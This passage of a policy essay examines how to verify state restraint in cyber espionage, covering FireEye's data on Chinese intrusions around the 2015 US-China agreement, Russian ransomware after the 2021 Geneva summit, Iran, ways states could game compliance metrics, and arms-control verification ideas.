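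FireEye is unlikely to have invented the decline in Chinese activity to sell its services. In August 2016 it announced that it would lay off about a tenth of its staff, and its executives blamed the decline. However, it did not publish how many organisations it was monitoring in each period, so outsiders could not calculate a rate.

### Why the last months of the chart are the weakest

The chart shows the number of intrusions active in each month, so an intrusion that lasted ten months appears ten times. MIT Technology Review mistakenly described the chart as showing attacks per month. At 70 new attacks a month, the total of 262 would have been reached in less than four months.

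This makes the latest months look quieter than they were, because an intrusion can appear on the chart only after somebody finds it. Suppose that six intrusions begin every month, that each lasts ten months, and that the victim finds each one at the end of its tenth month. The true number of active intrusions is always 60. An analyst who draws the chart at the end of May 2016 would see this:

| Month | Truly active | Visible at the end of May 2016 |
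|---|---|---|
| August 2015 | 60 | 60 |
| November 2015 | 60 | 42 |
| February 2016 | 60 | 24 |
| April 2016 | 60 | 12 |
| May 2016 | 60 | 6 |

In this invented case the count falls by 90% although the hackers have changed nothing.

Late discovery cannot explain why the real chart fell before the promise, though. In the same simple model, it could make 70 active intrusions look like 10 in September 2015 only if intrusions lasted more than five years on average. A few Chinese intrusions have lasted that long, but such a high average is implausible. Between mid-2014 and the summer of 2015, therefore, either FireEye's customers probably experienced fewer intrusions or the hackers changed how well they hid.

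The eight months after the promise would show whether China kept its word, and in that time the visible number fell only from about ten to a little under ten. Late discovery could have hidden a rise in that period, and chance alone could produce a change that small.

### Thirteen groups that carried on

FireEye saw 13 of the 72 groups break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. It described ten cases from around that time. Three groups entered four semiconductor firms, and others got into a healthcare organisation, a media company and an aerospace company. FireEye did not report seeing files leave the network after the promise in any of the ten cases. In two of them the hackers had gathered files, probably to remove them. One set concerned navigation software and the other technology used in American military projects.

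Even the intrusions that FireEye did see cannot show whether China broke its promise, which covered only theft for commercial purposes. FireEye's study measured the volume of hacking, and the company acknowledged that it often could not tell commercial theft from national-security espionage without knowing who used the files. It gave navigation technology as an example. Nobody has published a count of commercially motivated thefts for the years before and after 2015.

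The groups also behaved differently from one another. One kept using the same tools and servers against chemical companies in Germany, Japan and the United States from mid-2014 to June 2016. Another apparently stopped breaking into American organisations and turned to Taiwan, India and Japan, though it still used hacked American servers. FireEye found no sign of the coordinated change one might have expected if Beijing had given every group the same order.

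### Two readings from one company

FireEye concluded that the agreement was one point in a series of changes that had been under way for years, not a "watershed moment". Its vice president Daniel McWhorter told MIT Technology Review that China could accept the deal because it had already changed direction. Kevin Mandia, FireEye's chief executive, gave American pressure more credit in an interview with Fortune (2016), citing the embarrassment of Mandiant's 2013 report, the indictment and the threat of sanctions.

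A year later Christopher Porter, FireEye's chief intelligence strategist, drew a more optimistic conclusion from the same data. In *Private Sector Cyber Intelligence Could Be Key to Workable Cyber Arms Control*, Porter (2017) argued that companies like his had supplied the evidence that China was keeping its word. He described a steady decline before the agreement and then a rapid drop in the theft of American intellectual property to "near-zero levels". He wrote that the private sector, by proving the broad trend, may have kept a few ambiguous incidents from dominating American politics. He added that companies should inform governments and let them decide who has broken an agreement.

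Porter's description goes beyond the 2016 study, which counted intrusions rather than thefts. The count in the study's chart was also already down to about ten by September 2015, so it could not have fallen much afterward. He also cited a separate internal FireEye study that found far less Chinese hacking of genetic research companies after the agreement. Because China's five-year plan gave that field priority, this finding is better evidence about commercial motives than the overall total, although FireEye did not publish the study.

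Porter's argument from scale is more persuasive. He conceded that FireEye could have missed thefts by stealthier hackers, from companies that buy no outside security, or from the overseas subsidiaries of American firms. But FireEye's customers included more than half of the Fortune 500, and he thought it almost certain that the earlier volume of theft could not have continued without any security company or victim noticing. This is a good reason to reject the idea that nothing had changed, but it does not rule out a fall of a third, for example, combined with better concealment.

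Porter also mentioned a "growing collection of business intelligence", which he thought was probably meant to help Chinese competitors in negotiations. He considered this compatible with the agreement because the hackers were not taking clearly civilian technology. But the presidents' promise also covered "confidential business information". If Porter was right about the purpose, the collection he considered compliant probably broke that promise.

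American officials were more cautious in public. NSA director Michael Rogers testified in April 2016 that hacking from China had declined, and CIA director John Brennan said that summer that his agencies were finding fewer attacks. Their statements were useful support, but neither man published a number. A senior official told Fortune in June that the government was not ready to say China was complying fully, and that FireEye's study would feed into its monitoring.

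### What came out later

Asked in November 2018 whether China was violating the agreement, Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, replied, "We think they are," but added that the number of attacks had fallen "dramatically" since 2015, according to the Reuters report in the South China Morning Post's *Is China violating anti-hacking agreement with the US?* Both statements can be true because China had promised to stop the attacks, not just reduce them. C4ISRNET's *What happens when the US-China cyber agreement isn't working* (2018) quotes Joyce as saying that China's behaviour had eroded over the previous year. In July 2018 William Evanina, the US government's counterintelligence chief, told reporters that the deal had produced only a "lull" (Defense One (2018)). China's foreign ministry said the accusations had no factual basis.

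American indictments supplied the most specific evidence:

- In 2017 prosecutors charged three people at Boyusec, a Chinese company that seems to have worked for the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. The alleged victims were Moody's Analytics, Siemens and Trimble, which makes satellite positioning equipment. Prosecutors stressed that the technology stolen from Trimble had no military applications, which makes this one of the clearest alleged breaches.
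- In 2020 prosecutors charged two freelance hackers who, they said, had the acquiescence and help of Ministry of State Security officers. Whether their thefts count depends on how one reads "knowingly support".
- In 2021 prosecutors accused a group known as APT40 of stealing commercial secrets in October 2015, one month after the promise.

Vanderlee (2022) discussed the last two cases in *China's Capabilities for State-Sponsored Cyber Espionage*, testimony on behalf of Mandiant. Segal and Laskai saw little chance that indicted hackers would stand trial, so courts are unlikely to test the evidence.

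Suppose Washington had promised to ease some export controls after one year if the thefts stopped. In September 2016, reviewers would have had FireEye's chart, reassuring remarks from the NSA and CIA, and no public case that clearly broke the terms. They would probably have approved the easing. The APT40 allegation about October 2015 became public almost five years later.

In March 2018 the US trade office concluded that China was continuing a policy, more than a decade old, of hacking American firms for their trade secrets, and the Trump administration based tariffs on the investigation. The Strategist's *Careful what you wish for* (2018) notes that most of the thefts detailed in the findings, including those from SolarWorld and Westinghouse, took place before 2015, and that few known intrusions since then clearly broke the agreement's terms. Public information covers only a fraction of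 the activity, so the investigators may have been right, but the same argument could support almost any conclusion.

Later counts disagree on how long the decline lasted. Vanderlee testified that the volume Mandiant observed fell by at least half between 2013 and 2016. Recorded Future (2023) still described Chinese hacking as lower in volume than in the 2000s and early 2010s, with targets chosen more deliberately. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, reported an American assessment that the rate had returned to its pre-agreement level. A CSIS survey of 224 publicly reported cases of Chinese spying on the United States since 2000 found a sharp dip after the deal that reversed within a year. The survey includes bribed insiders as well as hackers, and it averages only about ten cases a year, so a handful of cases could create or erase a dip.

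Counting intrusions also misses changes in what each one achieves. In 2017 the accounting firm PwC described how a Chinese group, APT10, broke into companies that manage other firms' IT systems and used that access to reach their customers. The Council on Foreign Relations has argued that the correct measure is the effect on American economic interests, not the number of attacks. Nobody has measured that effect well enough to detect a change. Segal and Laskai cite a commission that put the annual loss from all theft of American intellectual property at over $300 billion and attributed 50 to 80% of it to China. China's share could therefore fall from $240 billion to $160 billion and still lie within the estimated range.

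### Which explanations the data can separate

| Explanation | What it predicts | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|
| The agreement caused the fall | A decline starting after September 2015 | Most of the decline came earlier |
| American pressure caused it | A decline after the exposure of Unit 61398, the indictment or the sanctions threat | The indictment fits, but activity peaked seven months after the exposure |
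| Chinese reforms caused it | A decline in hacking by the army during Xi's reorganisation | Fits |
| Hackers hid better | Thefts that surface years later | At least one alleged case, with the total unknown |
| Hackers moved to other targets | Increases elsewhere | More Chinese hacking in Russia and Southeast Asia |

The agreement did not start the decline, although it may have helped keep activity low for a while. Porter's argument from scale makes it very likely that something changed, and the 13 active groups show that hacking of companies continued. Beyond that, the data are not enough to distinguish between the explanations.

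American pressure and Chinese reform are especially hard to separate because they happened together. Xi had been cracking down since 2012 on officials who used state resources for private gain, and some army hackers seem to have been using them that way. According to MIT Technology Review, the 2014 indictment alleges that one state-owned company hired Unit 61398 to build a "secret" database of corporate intelligence. James Lewis told the magazine that China was complying because it wanted to modernise its army and reduce corruption, and that the losers were individual companies and army units, not China as a whole. If he is right, Beijing gave up hacking that it already wanted to end.

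The best-known part of the reorganisation came too late to have started the decline. China created the Strategic Support Force, which brought its military hackers under one command, on 31 December 2015, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022). By then the chart had already reached its lowest point, or nearly had. Earlier steps fit the timing better, including a cyber policy group that Xi set up and led from February 2014.

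Separate counts for hackers from the army and the Ministry of State Security would have helped explain the decline, but the published chart combines all 72 groups. If the indictment had frightened everyone, both counts should have fallen, whereas a reorganisation could have cut the army's share while the ministry's grew. Adam Kozy, a consultant on Chinese hacking, linked the army's reforms to the ministry's rise after 2015 as the main agency for economic espionage (Kozy 2022). Vanderlee reported that groups tied to the army now concentrate on their own regions, while the ministry's groups work much more widely and are more likely to target the United States. This favours the reform explanation, but Beijing may have hurried the reform because foreigners had exposed the army's hackers.

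It is also hard to tell restraint from concealment, because the work passed to more skilled hackers. Greg Austin of the EastWest Institute suggested that Chinese hackers may instead have become more selective. They used to collect everything they could reach and sort it later, so a unit looking for military uses of solar panels might also have taken price lists. More selective theft would have reduced the apparent commercial spying even if the hackers' aims had not changed.

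Chinese hacking did shift to other targets, but the size of the shift is unknown. Kaspersky, which has a good view of Russia, reported that Chinese attacks on Russian industry nearly tripled. None of the 262 intrusions FireEye counted were in Russia, so its chart could not have shown the shift. More hacking of Russia would not have broken China's promise to the United States, and China could still have been showing real restraint towards American companies. The method of theft may also have changed. Vanderlee cited one indictment that describes hacking for aircraft-engine secrets from 2010 to 2015, and another that describes an insider at an American aerospace company stealing similar technology from 2016 to 2018.

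Segal and Laskai gave two explanations for the renewed thefts. Beijing may never have meant to stop, only to avoid getting caught, or it may have lost interest in the deal once Washington turned to tariffs and investment restrictions. The alleged theft in October 2015 supports the first explanation, and Joyce's remark that behaviour worsened over the year to November 2018 supports the second. But one early theft does not show what Xi intended, and both explanations could be right about different groups.

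### Russian ransomware after the Geneva summit

Ransomware victims know they have been attacked, because the gangs lock their files and demand payment, so Russia's restraint at first seemed easier to measure. On 16 June 2021, a month after a gang's attack shut down the Colonial Pipeline and disrupted fuel supplies on the American east coast, President Joe Biden met Vladimir Putin in Geneva. Biden gave him a list of 16 critical infrastructure sectors that he said should be off limits to attack. Putin did not publicly promise to protect them, but the two governments agreed that their experts would talk. Washington mainly wanted Moscow to act against criminals on Russian territory.

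The list covered much of the American economy, including food and agriculture, and it soon led to a dispute over what counted as protected, as such lists tend to do. In September 2021 the BlackMatter gang attacked New Cooperative, an Iowa grain cooperative, and rejected the company's protest that it was critical infrastructure.

Two officials assessed Russia's restraint differently, one by what Moscow had done and the other by how many attacks there were. In September 2021 Paul Abbate, the FBI's deputy director, said he saw no indication that Russia had cracked down on the gangs. In November Chris Inglis, the White House's national cyber director, told Congress that there had been a "discernible decrease" in attacks, but that it was too soon to say whether Russia's leaders had caused it. Neither pointed to a published baseline. The FBI's complaint centre had started to track which ransomware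 victims belonged to the 16 sectors only in June 2021, the month of the summit.

American agencies, rather than restraint, could also have caused any drop in attacks that autumn. REvil, one of the most active gangs, disappeared from the internet in July, came back in September and went offline again in October after what Reuters reported was an operation by several governments.

On 14 January 2022 Russia's FSB announced that it had arrested members of REvil at Washington's request. An American official said that one of those detained was responsible for the Colonial Pipeline attack. Arrests are easier to observe than restraint, and these showed that Moscow could act when it chose to, but not how many gangs it still tolerated. The Washington Post reported that China had made a similar gesture before the 2015 summit by arresting some hackers. The American government never confirmed those arrests,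 and outside experts suggested that the men had supplied malware to the army but did not work in it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Top Five Cyber Policy Developments of 2015*.

Neither government had publicly tied a reward to the number of attacks or arrests. Russia invaded Ukraine six weeks after the arrests, and the talks collapsed. Nobody learned whether the January operation was the start of a policy or a single gesture during a crisis.

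### Iran and the nuclear deal

Unlike the other two cases, the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a measure and a reward that depended on it. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency checked Iran's nuclear sites, and the United States and its partners lifted sanctions in January 2016 after the agency reported that Iran had taken the required steps. But the deal did not mention hacking, so any change in Iranian cyber operations was a side effect, and governments set no baseline for it.

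Visible attacks on American targets did become rarer. In March 2016 prosecutors accused seven Iranians of flooding the websites of dozens of companies, mostly banks, with traffic between late 2011 and mid-2013. Those attacks ended months before the interim nuclear agreement of November 2013, so the easing of relations may explain the lull better than any signed text. The decline is less clear if one counts other victims and quieter operations. In late 2016 hackers erased computers in Saudi Arabia with Shamoon, malware that investigators link to Iran. In 2018 American prosecutors charged nine Iranians with hacking more than 100 American universities between 2013 and 2017, a period that included the negotiations and the first two years of the deal.

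The United States withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018. Within a day, the security company CrowdStrike warned its customers of a notable shift, with Iranian hackers sending malicious emails to diplomats and telecoms employees. Such a quick change might mean that Iran had been holding back, but it could also mean that analysts had begun to look harder. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Foreign Economic Espionage in Cyberspace* (2018) titled its section on Iran "An Increasing Cyber Threat". In June 2019, American officials warned of a further rise, including attacks that wipe data, but by then the two countries were close to open conflict in the Gulf, which alone could account for the increase.

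## How the measures could be gamed

Nobody tied a reward to FireEye's count of Chinese intrusions, so Beijing had little reason to manipulate it. A deal that tied rewards to such a count would give Beijing a reason to do so. Economists call this problem Goodhart's law. A statistical pattern tends to break down once officials use it to control people, because the people change their behaviour.

### Why a reward spoils a measure

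*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) studied the British government's targets for English hospitals and ambulance services in the early 2000s, when managers could lose their jobs over poor scores. Inspectors found evidence that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" late response times to bring them under an eight-minute target. One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling follow-up appointments, and 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result.

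An official who sees only that the target has been met cannot tell a real improvement from these tricks. Similarly, a government that sees only fewer reported intrusions cannot tell whether the other state held back, held back only where reviewers were looking, kept to the wording of its promise while defeating the purpose, or hid its breaches.

Hacking is easier to misreport than hospital waiting times. Inspectors could walk into a hospital, but a state keeps its hacking records secret and employs people whose job is to avoid notice. It can also read the same public reports as the reviewers and learn which of its operations outsiders have found. The counts are small, so hiding ten operations can cut a public total from 20 to ten.

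A measure can also fail without any cheating. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises Manheim and Garrabrant's classification of four ways a measure can diverge from its goal, only one of which involves a deliberate opponent. For example, a takedown of hijacked routers can lower the number of visible intrusions without any decision by the state to show restraint. Reviewers who find a misleading indicator therefore need evidence of intent before they accuse anyone of cheating.

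### Inflating the baseline and pausing for summits

A state that expects a deal could hack more in the year before the talks and then return to normal. This would mislead anyone who compared the year after the promise with the year before it. Suppose a state normally has 20 public incidents a year, lets the figure rise to 40 before the talks, and goes back to 20 afterwards. The apparent cut is 50% measured against the inflated year and 25% against the average of the three years before the talks. There is no cut against the median of the five years before the talks, which is still 20.

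Carrying out extra operations to raise the baseline before negotiations is risky, because they raise it only if somebody finds them and blames the state. The state would be inviting accusations, and perhaps sanctions, just as talks began. No government is publicly known to have done this with hacking.

A related problem could arise if negotiators reset a hacking baseline every year, because a state would have reason to cut slowly and save some reductions for later. This problem is better documented in other fields. Bevan and Hood quote the advice that a wise Soviet factory director fulfils the plan by 105%, "but never 125 per cent". Planners based each year's target on the previous year's output, so a director who far exceeded the plan got a harder target the next year.

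A state could pause its hacking while it is being measured and lose only a few months of stolen files. English hospitals did something similar when they brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while officials were measuring emergency waiting times.

FireEye saw a dip in Chinese hacking before Xi's 2015 visit to the United States and thought Beijing might have arranged it. In Reuters' *Chinese computer hackers hit pause ahead of Obama summit* (2015), three security executives also described a slowdown, although Kevin Mandia admitted he was judging by "how often my phone has been ringing". CrowdStrike had seen no significant change.

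A more recent fall is just as hard to interpret. *Chinese Nation-State Threat Activity Falls Sharply in Q2 and Q3 2026* (Coker, 2026) reports that the security company Trellix saw Chinese activity decline by 41.4% from April to September. Donald Trump visited Beijing in May, and by late August Washington was expecting a visit from Xi, so the dates fit a diplomatic pause. But Trellix's researchers linked the trend to Chinese military activity around Taiwan and to changing intelligence priorities. They also warned that the hackers might only have changed targets or infrastructure, or become harder to detect.

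If a state pauses its hacking before a summit, defenders can still find the footholds its hackers keep. They may also later discover intrusions from the months that seemed quiet, and a review period of several years would include the time after the summit, when activity could resume.

### Moving the work to other hackers or other victims

A government could lower the number of incidents analysts attribute to it by passing operations to contractors or criminals it tolerates. Intrusions at protected sites would not decrease, and unattributed cases would probably increase.

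Using contractors reduces the government's control. Contractors can sell their access to others, work for themselves or talk about their work, and a ministry that relies on them may find it hard to stop them. Beijing already uses companies such as the one in Nanjing behind QTFY, but this practice predates any deal that would reward it, so it is not evidence of gaming.

Blaming criminals is even easier than hiring them. Chinese officials at the Geneva meeting in December 2024 attributed Volt Typhoon to a criminal organisation but did not persuade the Americans, according to WFIN's *Chinese officials claimed behind closed doors PRC played role in US cyberattacks*, which summarises the Wall Street Journal's report.

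The state could instead keep hacking but choose different victims. If a promise covers organisations in the United States, hackers can target an American company's subsidiary or supplier in another country. A count of victims in the United States would then fall, but a worldwide count that classified victims by owner might not. The state might get poorer information, since a subsidiary may not hold the best designs, and it might start new quarrels with the countries where the victims are.

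Those countries may be less able to notice intrusions and less willing to complain about them. According to Just Security, an American law and policy journal, the Philippines has only around 200 highly certified cybersecurity professionals. When Beijing-backed hackers stole sensitive military data from the Philippine government, Manila did not officially accuse China, its largest trading partner. If a state moved fifty intrusions from the United States to countries like this, a worldwide dataset could record only ten of them, and reviewers would mistake the missing forty for a reduction.

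The rise in Chinese hacking of Russia after 2015 is the closest known case, though nobody has shown that Beijing moved those operations to make its figures for American targets look better. Trellix's 2026 figures are even weaker evidence, because Trellix offers a change of targets as only one possible explanation.

### Unused access and private AI models

Hackers who already have access to a system can stop using it and wait. Counts of new intrusions and stolen files would fall, but the threat to a waterworks, for example, would stay the same. Volt Typhoon kept some footholds for at least five years, and Silent Train shows that a brief intrusion may leave little behind. In both cases, though, the hackers were probably trying to avoid discovery, not to earn a reward for restraint.

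Thorough searches of the protected sites could still find the access. Waiting also has a drawback, because hackers who never check their footholds don't know which ones still work.

A promise about AI would be easier to evade, because a state that ran its own models would no longer appear in AI companies' reports. Victims would still see the speed and scale of its attacks, though. The state would also have to pay for computers and staff, and it might get a weaker model.

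States may be adopting such tools for ordinary reasons. *China-Linked Hackers Suspected in AI-Assisted Breaches of Federal Agencies* (Bosch, 2026) reports that American officials believe hackers used ARTEX, the open-source AI tool, in recent intrusions involving the CIA, the FBI and the Department of Agriculture. Attackers can run an open-source tool with a commercial model or with one of their own, so choosing ARTEX does not by itself show that they were avoiding the AI companies.

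CSIS's *Why China Is Now a Peer Competitor to the United States* repeats suggestions that China built its own version of Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, a few years ago to find software flaws. If the suggestions are correct, the AI companies' reports never covered China's best tool, and a baseline built on those reports would have been wrong from the start.

### False signs and pressure on companies

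A state can plant evidence that points to someone else. The clearest case is the attack on the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea. Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* recounts that research teams blamed Russia, China and North Korea within days of finding the malware. Kaspersky's team found seemingly conclusive evidence of Lazarus, a North Korean group, but it was forged. Britain's NCSC, quoted in CCDCOE's *Olympic Destroyer (2018)*, found that Russia's GRU had tried to pass as North Korean and Chinese hackers.

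The deception eventually failed, but under a deal it would need to last only until the reward arrived. False signs distort the count for two states at once, because the culprit looks better and the framed state looks worse. The main risk is that the framed government has a strong reason to investigate, and being exposed would embarrass the culprit more than being caught in an ordinary hack. The number of attacks on the target would be the same whoever was blamed.

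A state can lower the published count directly by pressing companies not to publish. The best-known instance is the reported removal of China's name from Palo Alto Networks' study, although the company denies that fear of retaliation was the reason. If executives did hope to avoid retaliation, they were disappointed, because China's internet regulator opened a security review of the company's products in August 2026. Xinhua's *China's cybersecurity regulator conducts review of Palo Alto Networks products* (2026) gives the official reasons as protecting critical infrastructure and national security, and does not mention the company's research.

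A state's pressure on companies not to name it weakens as the state punishes those that do, because a company that has already lost its Chinese customers, for example, has less to fear from naming China. Reports from companies with no business in the measured state would still show its activity, as would victims' reports to their own governments.

### When the rewarding government looks away

Bevan and Hood point out that the officials who set targets also have reasons to cheat. They warn of a "Nelson's eye" game, named after the admiral who put a telescope to his blind eye, in which a government wants better numbers and avoids asking how managers got them. A president who has announced a breakthrough with Beijing is in much the same position, because both governments would prefer a report that the hacking has stopped.

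In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that Washington had halted plans to sanction China's Ministry of State Security over Salt Typhoon, to avoid derailing that year's trade truce. The evidence is fairly good but narrow. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources, including officials. Reuters repeated the story in *US halted plans to sanction Chinese spy agency to maintain trade truce* but could not immediately verify it. In Axios' *How China is shackling Trump's cyber agenda* (2025), the Treasury declined to comment, and an American official neither confirmed nor denied the pause but said trade relations would not compromise security.

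Other decisions are consistent with this explanation. The Standard's *US China trade detente fuels mothballing of key China tech curbs* reports, also from unnamed sources, that the administration shelved a ban on China Telecom's American operations ahead of a planned leaders' meeting in April 2026, and put on hold a proposed ban on TP-Link routers. There was a precedent under Obama. *Obama administration will hold China sanctions after all* (Hackett, 2015) cites a report that officials wanted to avoid "casting a shadow over Xi's visit".

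These reports concern punishment, and none shows that officials altered or buried an intelligence finding. Axios wrote that the administration had not responded publicly to Salt Typhoon, but the FBI and allied agencies had already issued a public warning about the group that year. A reviewer should not use the number of sanctions or indictments as an indicator of hacking, because it depends so much on current diplomacy.

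Washington does not always delay announcements that could burden a summit, though Financial News (2026), a South Korean newspaper, noted that officials may do so. The Justice Department announced its action against QTFY in August 2026, about a month before Xi was due in the United States. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Highly Vulnerable to Cyber Threats From China* groups the seizure with takedowns in 2024 and 2025. Two days after the announcement, the department changed "victims" to "targets", most likely because the first version was wrong, but with a summit a month away, outsiders could not rule out a diplomatic reason.

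A leader can also weaken the evidence without changing the data. When asked in May 2026 about Chinese intrusions into American infrastructure, Trump replied, "Well, you don't know that," and then called them "very possible", according to Defense One (2026). His own agencies had stated their findings with high confidence. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* reads his remarks as conceding that the two countries' hacking is comparable.

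Peirce (2025), of the Center for a New American Security, argues that silence from senior U.S. leaders leads Beijing to believe that Washington has accepted its cyber operations. If so, a government that plays down hacking to protect a deal may encourage more hacking.

Opponents of a deal can also distort the record by leaking a finding or delaying its release until it would do more damage. The Chinese remarks in Geneva reached the press four months later, during a tariff fight, and the leakers' motive is unknown. If a review had been due that month, the leak might have made it fail, even though the intrusions were years old. Publishing ten old cases at once would similarly distort any count based on publication date.

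Sorting cases by the date of the break-in removes most of that distortion. To guard against suppression, agencies could record and date each finding before political officials decide whether to announce it. An inspector could later compare these records with the public announcements. A government can still pressure its inspectors, and Bevan and Hood found that inspectors in England were only partly independent.

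### Making the measures harder to game

Bevan and Hood's first remedy is to keep people uncertain about exactly what officials are checking at any given time. People should still know the rules in advance and see afterwards how officials applied them. Bevan and Hood compare this to speed cameras, which drivers can see without knowing whether a particular one is switched on.

Under a hacking deal, both governments could have the list of protected utilities, but only the defending government would know which ones it was searching. It needs no permission to search its own utilities. Suppose hackers have access to 10 of 100 protected utilities and investigators search 20 at random. The chance that they miss all 10 is about 10%. If a search detects an intruder only half the time, the chance of finding nothing rises to about 34%. If investigators search a new random 20 the next year, the chance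 of finding nothing in either year is about 12%.

Secrecy about thresholds matters for the same reason. Bevan and Hood discuss Harold Shipman, an English doctor who murdered at least 215 patients and seems to have been able to stop when he thought he was under suspicion. They expect he would have kept the number of murders below any published alarm level. A state that knows it will lose its reward at ten incidents can aim for nine. But if the indicators are undisclosed, the measured state may suspect that its rival invented them afterwards. Lodging a sealed, dated list with a third party before the review would partly address this suspicion.

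Using several sources makes cheating harder if they are not all exposed to the same pressure, because a tactic that lowers one indicator often does not change another.

The baseline should cover several years and end before anyone had publicly proposed a deal, when hackers had no reason to manipulate their numbers. Bevan and Hood trust historical data more than data that people know officials will use for the same reason. But a long baseline includes years when detection was worse, so reviewers would also need to correct for that.

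A promise defined by its effect, such as a ban on unauthorised access to named utilities, is easier to check. It is also harder to game, because an intrusion counts the same if the state hands the work to contractors or switches AI models. One such demand, in Vish's *Cyber Redlines and China* (2026), is that Chinese hackers leave American power grids, water plants and transport systems.

Under such a ban, however, an innocent state could lose its reward if criminals or a third government broke into one of the utilities. An opponent of the deal might even arrange such a break-in. A sensible compromise would be to investigate any intrusion at a protected site and withhold the reward only if investigators connected the intrusion to the state. Attribution would be needed again, but only for a few cases that both sides had agreed to examine closely.

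### Whether forced concealment is a gain

Some defenders of conditional deals would accept some cheating because hiding every operation takes time and people. *The Cyber Gap*, by Ferren, Segal and Doshi, calls for the United States and its partners to build shared visibility into Chinese campaigns and impose costs on them. The proposal concerns defence, not rewards, but the same reasoning applies, because hackers who have to hide more carefully work more slowly and have fewer people free for the next target.

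Suppose a state can run either 100 ordinary operations a year, of which defenders detect 40, or 40 well-hidden ones, of which they detect four. If it switches to the second method, detections fall by 90% and actual operations by 60%. A reviewer who relied on the number of detections would overstate the state's restraint, although the state would in fact be running fewer operations.

That number overstates the benefit, because the state would presumably keep the 40 operations it valued most. In 2016, FireEye described the Chinese threat as "less voluminous but more focused, calculated, and still successful" (quoted in BuzzFeed News' *China-Based Hackers Launch Fewer Attacks On U.S., Report Finds*). Better concealment also deprives defenders of warnings, and it could become easier as AI agents take over the tedious work of modifying tools until security software no longer detects them.

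Fewer and quieter thefts of designs may well be an improvement worth a modest reward. The same change in intrusions into a power grid probably isn't, since one hidden foothold can do as much damage as a visible one and is harder to remove.

The table shows whether each tactic would make an indicator falsely suggest restraint. "Attributed incidents" are incidents in the rewarding country that public reports blame on the state, and "intrusions at protected sites" are those the sites discover in normal operation, whoever is responsible.

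| Tactic | Attributed incidents | AI companies' cases | Intrusions at protected sites | Random searches of protected sites | Intelligence on orders and contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking more before talks | Yes, with a short baseline | Yes, with a short baseline | Yes, if the extra hacking hit them | No | No |
| Pausing around a summit | Yes, for some months | Yes, for some months | Yes, for some months | No, if the hackers kept their access | No |
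| Using contractors or criminals | Yes | In part, if the company calls it crime | No | No | In part |
| Moving to other countries or subsidiaries | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Keeping access unused | Yes | Yes | Yes | In part, since searches miss some | In part |
| Running private AI models | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Planting signs of another state | Yes | In part | No | No | In part |
| Pressing companies not to publish | Yes | In part, if the company has business there | No | No | No |

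## Obtaining evidence that both sides agree to share

A hacking state can count its own intrusions and list the networks it can still enter, while victims, security companies and inspectors have to guess at both. A government that wanted a reward might agree to share some of this information, as the nuclear powers once let foreign inspectors visit their missile bases.

### Why weapons inspections transfer badly

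*Arms Control and Its Applicability to Cyberspace* (Reinhold and Reuter, 2024) describes the treaties in which inspection worked. The American-Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles, in force from 1988, banned all missiles of certain ranges and their launchers, set a deadline for destroying them and provided for on-site inspections. An annex to the Chemical Weapons Convention prescribes how inspectors collect, handle and analyse samples. In both cases inspectors could find and count physical objects, and a missile could not be restored once it was destroyed.

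Code is easy to copy, so inspectors can't confirm that a state has given up a tool. If the contractor's government agreed to delete the tool used to break into the pump maker, inspectors could watch the deletion but couldn't show that nobody had kept a copy on a memory stick, which would work just as well as the original.

Much of the software also has innocent uses. A program that looks for weak VPN gateways is useful both to an intruder and to a company checking its own equipment. Reinhold and Reuter point out that some definitions of a cyber weapon depend on its target, purpose and intended damage, which people can judge only after its use. Arms control, however, needs to classify a weapon beforehand.

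Inspection also reveals too much. A missile still works after a foreign inspector has looked at it, but an inspector who sees an unpublished software flaw can report it to the manufacturer, and every tool that relies on the flaw stops working once customers install the fix. The inspector's government could also keep the flaw secret and use it. An honest state therefore has good reason to disclose very little.

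Even well-designed inspections depend on political relations. In 2023, Russia suspended its part in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. The United States then revoked the Russian inspectors' visas, and all checking stopped.

### Showing something without showing everything

Arms control has usually begun with limited measures that everyone could accept. The 1963 test ban still allowed nuclear tests underground. Reinhold and Reuter, two peace researchers at the Technical University of Darmstadt, envision the same gradual approach for cyberspace. Their ideas, some developed with other colleagues, can be ranked by how much a state would have to reveal.

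1. **Talk.** Governments exchange military doctrines and keep lines open for a crisis. Many states have tried this.
2. **Agree on what counts as a weapon.** Reinhold and Reuter would classify software by technical features that people can measure before anyone uses it. Plausible examples are whether a program spreads by itself or can erase data. No treaty uses such a test.
3. **Compare stockpiles privately.** Each state encodes the software flaws it knows about, and a cryptographic protocol finds the ones that appear on both lists without revealing the rest. The states can then report the shared flaws to the manufacturers. The researchers tested a design on computers, but no governments are known to have used it.
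4. **Keep records that could clear a suspect.** A state stores data about its networks' connections in a form that it cannot secretly alter later. If someone accuses it, it can show that the attack did not come from those networks. This too is only a proposal.

The private comparison avoids the worst problem with inspection, because each side gives up only flaws that its rival already has. If one state holds 30 flaws and the other 25, with six in common, both lose six. But a state that submitted only 15 of its 30 would probably have about three matches, and nobody could tell that it had cheated. The comparison also doesn't measure how often either state breaks into computer systems. AI models that find new flaws quickly would make the lost flaws easier to replace.

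The stored records would help an honest government clear a particular army unit, but not the whole state. The contractor could work from a rented flat, and Volt Typhoon's hackers reached their victims through other people's routers.

States have also tried controlling sales. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of governments that coordinate their export controls, added certain hacking software to their lists. Russia belongs to the group, but China does not. The controls apply only to exports, so a member can comply fully without limiting its own hacking.

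Reinhold and Reuter note that a treaty can set a ceiling above what both sides currently have, because a known ceiling calms fears of a secret build-up. A cap on intrusions could also calm such fears, but staying under a generous cap would not show restraint.

### Whether a treaty can do without proof

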